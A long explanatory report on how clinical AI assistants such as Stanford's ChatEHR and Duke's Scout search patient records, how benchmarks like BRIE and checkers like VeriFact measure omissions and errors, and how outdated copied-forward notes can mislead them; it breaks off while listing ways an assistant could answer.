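Suppose that in November a doctor asks an assistant whether Mrs. Doyle takes a blood thinner. The March discharge summary records that the team stopped it, but eleven later notes contradict that. Stanford and Duke have each built an assistant and published the steps it takes to answer a question like this.

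### Stanford's ChatEHR

The doctor opens ChatEHR in a tab inside the patient's record. She uses a menu to choose the period to cover and the kinds of data to include, such as notes, medication orders, laboratory results or records from other institutions. Shah and colleagues found that about a third of sessions use every kind of data.

These settings can exclude the answer before the model reads anything. If the doctor picks the last six months, the model won't see the March summary but will still see newer notes that contain the old phrase. If she also leaves out medication orders, she removes the best remaining evidence against "on apixaban".

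The software then gathers the selected data into a single timeline, adds the doctor's question, and sends everything to a model. Most answers arrive in under 20 seconds. For large records the wait can reach 50 seconds, and gathering the data takes two-thirds of that time.

A timeline can run to 20 million tokens. The software splits one that long into chunks, sends them in parallel, and combines the responses into one answer. Each response draws only on its own chunk. If the March summary and the autumn notes fall in separate chunks, one response could be that the team stopped Mrs. Doyle's apixaban after a bleed, and the other that she takes it. The second response would be wrong, but a simple rule of preferring recent information would select it because it comes from the newer notes.

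ChatEHR's standing instructions tell the model to use only the notes provided, and to explain when the answer is missing or may lie outside the chosen period. These instructions help when information is missing, but not when a false statement appears in eleven notes.

Reading widely can help. One pilot user described a lymph node biopsy that showed a cancer whose type was still uncertain after almost 70 stains. ChatEHR found a diagnosis of squamous cell carcinoma from another institution, and a second group of specialists then reached a definite diagnosis. But ChatEHR's summaries contained slightly more than two unsupported claims on average. In early 2026 it gave no sources for its statements, so a doctor who wanted to check one had to search the chart. Stanford planned to add links to the exact place in the record.

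### Duke's Scout

Duke's assistant, Scout, searches in several steps, which Gao, Balu and colleagues describe in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. A main model, the orchestrator, first makes a plan. If notes alone can answer the question, it calls a component that finds the relevant passages and writes the answer. For harder questions it calls several components, each handling one kind of data. To work out how a drug affected a patient's laboratory values, for example, Scout can look up when doctors ordered the drug and then retrieve the results from that period.

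Each component passes on the identifier of every note or result it used. Scout turns these identifiers into citations, one for each claim, and clicking a citation opens an "evidence card" with the source passage.

Copied text can mislead this process both when Scout selects passages and when the doctor checks them. Any of the eleven notes would be relevant to a question about blood thinners, and Scout's published design includes no step that groups copies of the same sentence. If Scout chose an October note, the doctor would click the citation and find "atrial fibrillation, on apixaban" in a signed, recent document. The claim would be wrong, but the citation would show the doctor only that the sentence is in the record, not that it dates from February.

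Errors like this do occur, though their cause is unclear. Gao and colleagues hand-checked 187 claims from Scout's answers about five patients and found six without proper support. Some of these relied on outdated notes that newer ones contradicted, but nobody checked whether copying had kept the old information in the record. Two of the six were correct and only lacked the right citation.

Scout's users also choose a period to search. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analyzed 80,465 tasks from September 2025 to August 2026. In May 2026, 31.7% of tasks covered the patient's entire history. Between May and July, Duke replaced the entire-history option with a two-year window, now the longest ready-made option, and from July no task used the old one. Clinicians can still search the entire history by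 typing in the dates.

The reason was mainly cost. The median search of a full history cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Duke also wanted clinicians to think about how much of the record they needed. Cost is a weaker reason now, because model prices have fallen by more than 70% since Scout's first deployment. At the lower prices, the median full-history search would cost less than 50 cents.

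### The Scout trial

Gao and colleagues also ran a randomized crossover trial of Scout. Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each worked through ten patient records and filled in a structured form for each. For example, cancer staff compiled treatment histories for a tumor board, and psychiatrists listed every psychiatric drug a patient had tried. Each participant used Scout for five records and the EHR alone for the other five, and which they used first was assigned at random. Participants timed themselves, and when using Scout they could check its answers in the EHR before stopping the timer.

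A form took 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 minutes without it (geometric means), a reduction of 37.6%. Senior physicians scored each form from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the participant had used Scout. The trial tested whether Scout was noninferior, meaning that scores with it were lower by no more than a margin chosen in advance, here half a point. Accuracy averaged 8.28 with Scout and 8.08 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.20 points worse to 0.61 points better, so Scout was noninferior on accuracy. Completeness averaged 8.23 with Scout and 7.39 without, which suggests that people missed more when they searched by hand.

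The scores measure Scout and a clinician together, on forms that list exactly what to look for. A doctor who types a quick question gives the software much less guidance and may not check the answer. The team that built Scout ran the trial at its own health system, and five of the seven specialties had only two participants. The same physicians wrote the tasks, chose charts of patients they knew, and graded the results. Knowing the patients probably helped them notice omissions. The trial did not compare cluttered charts with tidy ones, so it does not estimate how much copied text slowed or misled anyone.

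### How BRIE tests the search

To find out what a model misses without a clinician's help, researchers need questions with known answers. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) built such a test, called BRIE, from Stanford records in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*. Each question is modeled on what a doctor admitting a patient might need to know about the patient's past, and the answer has to come from notes written before the admission.

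The questions cover 68 adults with a median of 400 earlier notes each and a maximum of 9,319. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted dated facts from the notes, removed repeats and wrote questions and answers from them, using the admission note to judge what would matter to the doctor. Fifteen physicians then reviewed the questions and answers, two for each question. They judged 83.7% of the 675 questions clinically relevant but only 73.3% naturally phrased. Cahoon and colleagues kept 508 questions. Both reviewers accepted the answer for 308 of these, and only one did for the other 200. Most of the disagreements the researchers looked into were about how much detail an answer needs.

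BRIE uses only notes, with no medication lists or laboratory tables, so it can't test whether a model would notice that Mrs. Doyle's medication list contradicts her notes.

Nine models from 2025 and the first half of 2026 answered the questions. The software gave them the record in five ways:

- With recent notes, it fills the context window with notes, starting from the newest. Claude Opus 4.7 can take about 925,000 tokens this way and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 150,000.
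- With capped recent notes, it does the same but stops at 180,000 tokens.
- Keyword retrieval cuts the notes into passages of 4,000 characters and passes on the 50 whose words best match the question.
- Semantic retrieval also passes on 50 passages but ranks them by similarity of meaning, so "blood thinner" can match "apixaban".
- In agentic search, the model makes a plan, searches the notes by keyword, date or type, opens the ones it wants and decides when to stop. Only the two Claude models tried this.

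ChatEHR works somewhat like the recent-notes method, except that it can split a record that is too long. Scout is closer to agentic search. BRIE tested neither system.

### Fact recall and fact precision

BRIE breaks each answer into single facts and compares them with the facts in the reference answer. Fact recall is the share of the reference facts that the model's answer contains. Fact precision is the share of the facts in the model's answer that the reference supports.

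Suppose someone asks an assistant what happened with Mrs. Doyle's blood thinner this year. The reference answer has four facts: she took apixaban, she had a bleeding ulcer, the bleed was in March, and the team stopped the drug. The assistant answers that she has atrial fibrillation, took apixaban, stopped it on her team's advice, takes metoprolol and had a gallbladder operation in 2009. The answer includes two of the four reference facts, so recall is 2/4, or 0.50. Two of its five facts are in the reference, so precision is 2/5, or 0.40.

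The other three facts are true, and they lower precision only because the reference leaves them out. The missing bleed is much more serious than the missing month, but both lower recall by the same amount. Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't account for clinical importance.

A smaller Google model did the scoring. Its recall judgments agreed with those of two human annotators at kappa values of 0.51 and 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.61, so the model was nearly as consistent as a person. Even so, small differences in score mean little.

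### Omissions and invented facts

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best recall in the main results, 0.78, when reading recent notes. In the detailed results, its recall is slightly higher, at 0.79 with recent notes and 0.80 with semantic retrieval. Even the best combination therefore missed at least a fifth of the reference facts.

Some of these misses are differences of interpretation. A question about a patient's last infection might call for the name of the bacterium or for the whole course of treatment. Cahoon and colleagues found at least one physician-approved alternative answer for 87 of the 100 questions they checked. Scoring each response against the approved answer that fitted it best raised recall by 0.12 on average. Even with this generous scoring, omissions remained. BRIE also has no human comparison, so 0.78 could be better or worse than a hurried resident would score.

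In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers were faithful to the chart, meaning that at least one passage supported them. "Mrs. Doyle takes apixaban" would count as faithful because eleven notes support it, even if she has since stopped taking it. The result is good evidence that these models seldom invent facts when they answer from notes, but very weak evidence that their answers are up to date.

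The recall score could miss the same problem. Under the grading instructions, a later event involving the same drug does not cancel an earlier one. An answer that included both "the team stopped apixaban in March" and "she takes apixaban" could get full credit for the first statement, and only its precision score would fall.

### Reading more or choosing better

The table gives recall for six of the nine models.

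| Model | Recent notes | Recent notes, capped at 180,000 tokens | Keyword retrieval | Semantic retrieval | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.75 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
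| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | not tested |

Letting a model read more notes helped very little. Removing the cap on input let Claude Opus 4.7 read five times as much text, but its recall rose by only 0.02. Semantic retrieval matched or beat supplying recent notes for almost every model, used 69% fewer tokens on average, and helped the cheaper models most. With Claude Opus 4.7, each question costs about $5.00 with a full context window and about $0.25 with 50 passages.

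Copied text can also crowd useful notes out of retrieval results. Near-identical passages get near-identical scores, and BRIE's method doesn't remove them before it fills the 50 places. Eleven copies of "on apixaban" would leave plenty of room for the March summary, but in a long hospital stay, a plan that residents copied forward for 60 days could fill every place and push out the one note that differs. Keyword retrieval also gives common words less weight, so each copied note that mentions apixaban makes the word a little less useful for finding the note that matters.

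Agentic search did worse than semantic retrieval with both Claude models, and worse than reading recent notes. The agent could search only by keyword, and its results listed each matching note's title, date and first 100 characters, newest first. Copied-forward notes often begin with the same words, so the list would give the model little basis for choosing among them. A search for "apixaban" in Mrs. Doyle's record would list the eleven later notes above the discharge summary. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after about four steps on average, although it could have taken 300, and an agent that finds the same statement in three notes has little reason to open more. Cahoon and colleagues did not test whether copied-forward notes explain the poor results, and a better-equipped agent might do much better. Scout's components, for example, can also look up orders and laboratory results directly.

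### Evidence that the model had and did not use

Models sometimes miss evidence that is in the text they receive. Cahoon and colleagues describe several cases in which Claude Opus 4.7 failed with recent notes and succeeded with semantic retrieval.

One question was about the most recent bone marrow biopsy of a patient with a history of myelofibrosis, a blood cancer that scars the bone marrow. When given recent notes, the model gave a contradictory answer about whether the biopsy existed. With semantic retrieval, it found the latest report, which described normal marrow function. That result makes a relapse less likely and would point the doctor toward other explanations.

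For another patient, who came in with a kidney infection, the model was asked about the most recent urinary tract infection. A doctor needs to know which bacterium caused that infection and which antibiotics worked against it, because the same one may be back. With recent notes, the model mixed up separate admissions and missed the culture report, so it left out the bacterium and the antibiotics that worked. With semantic retrieval, it identified *Klebsiella aerogenes* and reported the antibiotic test results and the treatment, ertapenem followed by ciprofloxacin.

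In a third case, a patient with a cough and shortness of breath had a 2019 lung function test that showed severe obstruction. The model missed the test when given recent notes but found it with semantic retrieval.

Cahoon and colleagues blame duplicated text and ambiguous dates. This explanation fits, since notes from several admissions that repeat one another's history make it hard to tell which infection was the latest. But BRIE does not vary the amount of duplication, and both methods drew on the same notes, including all the copies. With semantic retrieval, the model read less text, the text was closer to the question, and the passages came in order of relevance instead of date. Any of these changes could explain the better answers. The cases are also hand-picked, and each model answered each question only once per method, so some of the difference may be luck.

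### Questions that span several visits

A doctor often needs a history that no single note contains. BRIE has 232 questions that require facts from several places in the record and 276 that need only one source. Every model had lower recall on the multi-source questions, by an average of 0.12 with recent notes, 0.13 with semantic retrieval, 0.14 with keyword retrieval and 0.20 with agentic search.

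Retrieval probably loses more because it ranks each passage separately against the question. If the answer needs five facts from five admissions, all five passages have to rank in the top 50, including any that use different words from the question. A model that reads everything recent has a chance to notice them.

In one case, a stem cell transplant patient had a worsening facial rash, possibly a widespread shingles infection. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were asked about the patient's earlier rashes and their treatment. All three read recent notes, and none mentioned that clotrimazole and metronidazole had helped before or that the patient's chronic rash got worse with higher doses of ponatinib, a cancer drug. Without those facts, a doctor would find it harder to tell the old rash from the new one.

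Recall also varied with the topic of the question. With recent notes, it averaged 0.76 for questions about imaging and diagnostic tests, but 0.68 for existing illnesses and 0.67 for the progress of a disease. A scan happens once and has its own report, whereas a chronic illness appears in the history section of note after note, and a model has to work out which mentions describe a new episode and which repeat an old one. Asked about a patient's pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed alcohol-related episodes from December 2020 and May 2022 but left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. A doctor who saw only the two confirmed episodes could too easily assume that the patient's new pain was a third.

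### Old evidence

For 63 of the 508 questions, at least one supporting fact was more than 180,000 tokens back in the record. Recall on these questions was lower by 0.16 with recent notes and by 0.25 with the 180,000-token cap. For example, GPT-5.4 could not describe the original treatment plan for a patient's atrial fibrillation from recent notes, because the note with the plan no longer fit in its context window. The other methods showed no significant loss, because they can pick passages from any year.

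Copying helps keep old facts within reach. Clinicians carry them forward into new notes, so Cahoon and colleagues measured the distance to the most recent mention of each fact. Mrs. Doyle's 2009 gallbladder operation is in all eleven recent notes, so even a short window would include it. The facts that fall out of reach are the ones nobody copied, and each long new note pushes them further back.

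In Mrs. Doyle's record, the decision to stop apixaban is one of those facts. This November, Scout's two-year window would still include the March discharge summary. Two years after the bleed, the summary will drop out, but any newer note that still contains "on apixaban" will stay in.

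## How accurate are summaries written from real notes?

Researchers who closely check model summaries of real notes typically find two or three errors in each. In studies that count omissions, such as BRIE, they are the most common type of error, and models leave out more than physicians do. Researchers usually count errors by comparing the summary with the patient's record, so they can miss false statements that came from the record.

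### Checking a summary claim by claim

Like BRIE, many studies score a text by splitting it into single claims and checking each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) did this for short biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia as the source. It checks claims instead of whole sentences because one sentence often mixes true and false statements, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did. The score for one text works like BRIE's fact precision, except that each claim is compared with the source instead of a reference answer.

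A model's FActScore is its average score across the texts it writes, excluding cases where it declines to answer. Shah and colleagues describe this as the most common way to evaluate a summary, with the patient's record replacing Wikipedia as the reference.

Suppose an assistant summarizes Mrs. Doyle's record in November: "Mrs. Doyle is a 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, on apixaban. In March she came to the hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer and received two units of blood. She had her gallbladder out in 2019."

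| Claim | What the record contains | Verdict | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is 76 | Her date of birth | Supported | Yes |
| She has atrial fibrillation | The diagnosis, in many notes | Supported | Yes |
| She takes apixaban | "On apixaban" in eleven notes, "discontinued" in the medication list | Supported by the notes | Probably not |
| She had a bleeding ulcer in March | The March discharge summary | Supported | Yes |
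| She received two units of blood | Nothing | Hallucination | No |
| She had her gallbladder out in 2019 | An operation in 2009 | Inaccuracy | No |

The notes support four of the six claims, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67, although only three claims are likely to be true. If the assistant had written that the team stopped apixaban in March, the discharge summary would support that claim instead, and the score would still be 0.67. If the assistant had left the drug out, the score would fall to 3/5, or 0.60, even though the summary would be safer. A summary containing only her age and her atrial fibrillation would score 1.0, because the method ignores omissions.

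Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and statements in the source do not conflict or overlap. They chose Wikipedia partly because it is fairly consistent. Even so, of 30 claims they examined that checkers had marked as unsupported, one involved a Wikipedia page that contradicted itself. A record in which half the text is duplicated and some of it is out of date fits the third assumption much less well.

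### Using a model as the checker

Checking claims by hand is slow, so Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) automated it for patient records in *VeriFact*. Their software splits both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each summary statement, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant statements from the notes. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) then labels the summary statement "Supported", "Not Supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "Not Addressed" (absent from the notes).

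In one example, the notes supported 27 of the 30 claims in a model's summary for a man with an infected bile duct. One of the three unsupported claims was that he had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nurses' notes showed that doctors had put the tube in for a procedure.

Splitting text into claims can also create errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had not shown. The software extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound had found no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot detect.

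To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements from summaries about 100 intensive care patients, with three clinicians labeling each statement. On summaries written by a model, VeriFact's best agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 92.7% for whole sentences and 88.8% for single claims. The clinicians' highest agreement with one another was 88.5%, for single claims. Chung and colleagues compare the 92.7% with the 88.5% and suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but the two are nearly equal on single claims, and matching a consensus of several people is easier than matching one other person.

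High agreement is easy to reach when most statements are correct, as they were here. Among the individual claims that at least one clinician had labeled "Not Supported", the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time, barely better than chance. The number of errors found therefore depends a good deal on which clinicians review the summaries.

### When the record itself is wrong

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including outdated pasted text. A correction in a newer note doesn't help much, because the software can still retrieve the older one. The judge also did no better when given the statements with their dates than when given them ranked by relevance.

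ChatEHR's checker has a similar gap. Its instructions are to pass a fact the source text states explicitly and fail one the text contradicts. "On apixaban" meets both conditions, and the instructions have no rule for choosing between them.

The checker can also mark a true statement as unsupported. If Mrs. Doyle tells her doctor that she restarted apixaban last week, and the doctor puts this in a summary, the checker will find nothing recent in the record to support it. Physicians' summaries often contain information from the bedside or from colleagues, and VeriFact agreed less with clinicians on those summaries than on summaries written by the model.

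In a small study, *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's app. The summaries drew on symptoms, medicines and measurements that patients had entered, not on clinical notes. An LLM judge gave 103 summaries an average FActScore of 0.99. But clinicians at a London hospital trust who reviewed the app's summaries gave some of their lowest ratings, 2.5 to 3 out of 5, where they complained of outdated data. The summaries had not made clear which dates they covered. The judge and the clinicians used different criteria, so their scores are not directly comparable.

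### Rating scales

Clinicians can also rate a summary as a whole, which lets them mark it down for omissions. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) adapted an older scale for doctors' notes to create PDSQI-9, a scale for model summaries. Several of the developers work at Epic. Clinicians use its nine items to score whether the summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct and free of stigmatizing language, whether it cites its sources, and whether it reflects an understanding of the patient's condition.

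Seven physicians used the scale 779 times on summaries of 200 patients' notes. Its reliability was 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement. That figure is for the average of several raters' scores, so one physician's scores would be less consistent. Half the summaries also came from weaker models that the researchers had instructed to write badly, and raters agree more easily when some summaries are very poor.

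Summaries of longer notes scored lower on thoroughness (correlation -0.31), succinctness (-0.20) and organization (-0.19). Even the longer notes were short by hospital standards, since each patient had three to five notes with a median total of about 3,000 words. Croxford and colleagues did not measure how much of the text was duplicated, so the pattern may be unrelated to copying.

The older scale had separate items for whether a note was up to date and whether it was consistent. The developers dropped both because they thought other items covered them. A rater can still take points off for accuracy if a summary lists a drug the patient has stopped taking, but no item prompts the rater to check for this.

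In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a surgical team rated summaries of 62 consecutive charts in September 2025. Of these summaries, 84% scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy, while 45% got a negative score for thoroughness.

### ChatEHR in routine use

Shah and colleagues at Stanford measured errors in summaries that clinicians requested during ordinary work. They sampled 10% of ChatEHR conversations from September 9 to December 1, 2025, and the sample contained 719 summaries. Software cut each summary and the patient's record into overlapping passages of 500 characters. For each summary passage, it retrieved up to 200 similar passages from the record, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether they supported every relevant fact. A second step sorted the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

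The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged about four. The results were much the same as in the July 2025 pilot, in which 447 summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims. When people reviewed the pilot errors, most were of four types:

- The summary had events in the wrong order.
- It confused numbers, such as laboratory results or vital signs.
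- It credited an action to the wrong person.
- It misread the overall plan, for example by taking tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

The averages are a model's estimates and could be too high, because a true statement can count as a hallucination if the passage that supports it is not among the 200 retrieved. Those 200 passages hold at most about 17,000 words, while nearly two-thirds of ChatEHR's queries involve more than 90,000. Near-identical copies make it more likely that the supporting passage is left out, as they do in other kinds of retrieval. Researchers at Duke hand-checked some of the claims in Scout's answers that an LLM judge had flagged as errors and found that the patient's chart supported most of them.

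The averages also don't count omissions or false statements that the record appears to support. User feedback doesn't make up for this, since only about 5% of users left any.

### Models compared with physicians

A model's error rate is easier to interpret next to a physician's. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of the discharge summary for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Fourteen hospitalists, doctors who care for patients on the wards, then checked the model's narratives and the physicians' originals for errors against all the notes from each stay. Two hospitalists reviewed each pair, without knowing who had written which.

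A newer comparison, *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on a different type of document, the record of a senior physician's first ward round for patients with acute poisoning. The table gives the average number of errors per document in both comparisons.

| Author | Hallucinations | Inaccuracies | Omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
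| UCSF: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.23 | 0.93 | 1.75 | 2.91 |
| UCSF: physicians | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 1.82 |
| Poisoning: GPT-5.1 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1.45 | 2.31 |
| Poisoning: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 1.62 | 2.56 |
| Poisoning: physicians | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.38 |

In both comparisons, the models left out about twice as much as the physicians but did not invent more. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" were probably true, because a doctor writing a discharge summary may know things that aren't in the notes.

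The UCSF physicians, who included eight from primary care and nursing facilities, rated the model's narratives and the physician-written ones about equally for overall quality, but found the model's more concise and less comprehensive. They also rated the model's narratives higher for potential harm, at 0.84 versus 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7, though both averages are below the level for mild distress or inconvenience. Six errors in the model's narratives could have caused permanent harm or worse, and five of those were omissions. The physician-written narratives had five such errors, all omissions.

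*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool built into the EHR at NYU Langone Health in New York, using 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days from December 2023. Ten residents edited summaries by the model and by physicians as they would in practice, without knowing which were the model's. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

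Hospitalists then compared the edited versions and judged the model's more complete, but found that they also contained more confabulations, the study's term for invented statements. Overall scores were similar. The completeness finding is the reverse of UCSF's, perhaps because the tool was different or the residents had already filled some gaps.

The amount of editing measures effort rather than accuracy, because residents can only fix the errors they notice. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the NYU results, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient may be too short to find subtle errors.

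### A ten-week pilot at Stanford

Stanford also tried a summary tool, MedAgentBrief, on a working ward in a pilot published in May 2026. Every night the tool, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted a hospital course summary from the admission note and the latest note, revised it using the other notes in date order, and added citations. Eleven hospitalists received the drafts by email and could choose whether to use them.

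Over ten weeks, an agentic AI tool produced 1,274 draft summaries covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 57% of cases, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk.

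epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that many of the missing items were not in the notes the model read, because they were events after the overnight draft or laboratory and pathology results stored elsewhere. In other cases the model had not treated a detail as important. TechTarget adds that drafts sometimes understated how uncertain a diagnosis was.

The physicians were caring for these patients, so they were well placed to notice a missing event. But they gave feedback during a working day, a much lighter check than UCSF's, and rated fewer than a tenth of the drafts.

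### Why the error rates differ

Much of the variation in reported error rates comes from how errors are counted. VeriFact's example summary had 30 claims, three of which the notes did not support. That can be reported as 10% of claims, three errors per summary, or 100% of summaries with an error. Stanford's MedAgentBrief figures are percentages of summaries, while UCSF's are average numbers of errors per summary. If hallucinations fell at random, UCSF's average of 0.23 per summary would mean that about 20% of summaries had at least one, compared with 2% for MedAgentBrief.

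The source text also affects accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. Unlike live records, the notes had gaps where software had removed identifying details. In 15 cases the hallucination was GPT-4 filling in such a gap, for example with "headache".

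Record length differs even more. The UCSF researchers left out stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes because of the limits of the model they had planned to use. Long, heavily copied stays were therefore the least likely to be included, and summaries of them may be less accurate than the ones studied.

Reviewers also find more omissions when they search more thoroughly. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software listed ten possible omissions for each of 25 model-written hospital course summaries, and two clinicians reviewed the lists. At least one clinician judged 5.6 omissions per summary clinically meaningful, and both agreed on 2.8. UCSF's reviewers, who had no such list, found 1.75. LLM judges need calibrating too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a judge tested on notes with one planted omission each. On notes from real products, it detected more omissions but raised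 many more false alarms.

Better models make fewer errors, though the improvement may be smaller than expected. In the emergency department comparison, 33% of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, compared with 10% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-5.1 is about two years newer than GPT-4 Turbo, yet its omission count in the poisoning records is not far below GPT-4 Turbo's at UCSF, although the documents are too different for a firm comparison. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so current models may do better.

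### Which errors could come from the notes?

A copied sentence may lead to an inaccuracy when the record contains both the false version of a fact and the true one, but it cannot be the direct source of a hallucination, which by definition has no basis in the record. In ChatEHR's routine use, summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 1.60 were inaccuracies, so conflicting notes could explain at most about 69% of the unsupported claims.

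Copying could explain two of the pilot's error types. Copied text takes on the date and author of the new note, so a model could put events in the wrong order or credit the wrong doctor. Confused numbers could come from notes that each import several days of laboratory values. However, Shah and colleagues did not trace the errors to their sources, and a model can make all of these mistakes with a tidy record.

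Some errors come from statements that have gone out of date, even though no one copied them forward. In two of the emergency summaries, GPT-4 presented an interim plan as the final one. For one patient, the plan at a shift change was to wait for laboratory results and advice from psychiatry, but the final decision was that the patient could safely go home. The model clearly introduced other errors itself. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which analyzed 147 sets of comments from ten physicians, describes a summary that changed a patient's moderate narrowing of the aortic valve to severe, an error that could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

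Most of these counts exclude false statements that a summary repeats accurately from the notes, and there could be many of them. The copied text in the Oregon intensive care notes contained slightly more than one false or outdated statement per note. A summary that repeated them all could still have a FActScore of 1.0.

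## What do assistants do with outdated or contradictory statements?

Suppose Mrs. Doyle comes to the emergency department in November with slurred speech and weakness on one side, which are signs of a stroke. The doctor asks an assistant whether she takes a blood thinner. If the assistant wrongly answers yes, he may withhold a clot-dissolving drug that could spare her a lasting disability, and if it wrongly answers no, he may give her the drug and cause a serious bleed.

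Eleven notes written after her March bleed still include "on apixaban", but the March discharge summary and the medication list show that the team stopped the drug.

### Three simple rules and where they fail

A model that goes by either the most frequent statement or the most recent note will answer that Mrs. Doyle takes apixaban. The most recent note is misleading because its date shows when someone copied the phrase, not when anyone last checked it. Only the medication list leads to the answer that is probably right, but small changes to her case would change which rule works.

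| What happened | Most frequent statement | Most recent note | Medication list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team stopped apixaban in March, and eleven later notes repeat the old phrase | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| The same, but a doctor at another hospital restarted apixaban in August | Right by luck | Right by luck | Wrong |
| Yesterday her cardiologist doubled her metoprolol and typed this in his note, but has not yet changed the order | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
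| The newest note has a typing error that moves her 2009 gallbladder operation to 2019 | Right | Wrong | Not covered |

A better rule is to look for the latest entry that records a decision or a fresh check. For apixaban, that is the March discharge summary. This rule gives the right answer in every row except the second, where the local record doesn't mention the restart. But it only works if the software can tell a fresh statement from a copied one, and most notes don't include that information.

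*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on synthetic, non-medical problems in which a series of measurements and a written summary from a different period pointed to opposite predictions. Models followed the newer source more consistently than they followed an explicit statement about which source was reliable. If they do the same with patient records, a model could prefer the October copy of "on apixaban" even when instructed to prioritize the medication list.

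Hospitals can't simply tell the model to trust the medication list, either. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 mentions of medicines in Vanderbilt clinic notes with the same patients' structured medication history. Only 16.71% had an exact match at the same visit. The share rose to 54.88% when the same ingredient or broad drug category also counted as a match, and to 90.22% when the matching entry could be up to 30 days before or after the note.

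This doesn't mean that the structured history is wrong five times out of six, because some mismatches are only differences in naming and others disappear when somebody updates the history a week later. A loose match also proves little, since a note about one blood thinner could match an entry for another. A language model proposed the mentions, and an audit of 1,000 found only 582 valid. Still, a doctor's note often contains a change that the structured history lacks on the same day, and a model that always trusted the history would discard that change.

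The list may also leave out why a drug was stopped. Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* that the reasons often appear only in free-text notes. An assistant that read only Mrs. Doyle's list could answer the question correctly without mentioning the bleed, which a doctor would need to know about before restarting the drug.

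### Four ways to answer

An assistant can pick one version and present it as fact, for example "Yes, she takes apixaban." This answer is the quickest to read, but it gives the doctor no reason to check it. It is just as risky when it happens to be right, because the doctor can't tell whether the assistant had good grounds for it or guessed correctly.

An assistant can also pick one version and cite a source for it, in which case the doctor sees only one side of the conflict. A link to the March discharge summary would be very useful because it would show the doctor the bleed and the decision together. A link to an October note would only confirm that the note contains the phrase.

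The third option is to report the conflict: "Eleven notes since March include 'on apixaban', but the team stopped it in March after a bleeding ulcer, and the medication list shows it as discontinued. No entry records a restart." This takes a few seconds longer to read and leaves the decision to a doctor who has little time. It is worthwhile here because whether the patient is taking apixaban affects treatment, and the doctor can quickly check with the family.

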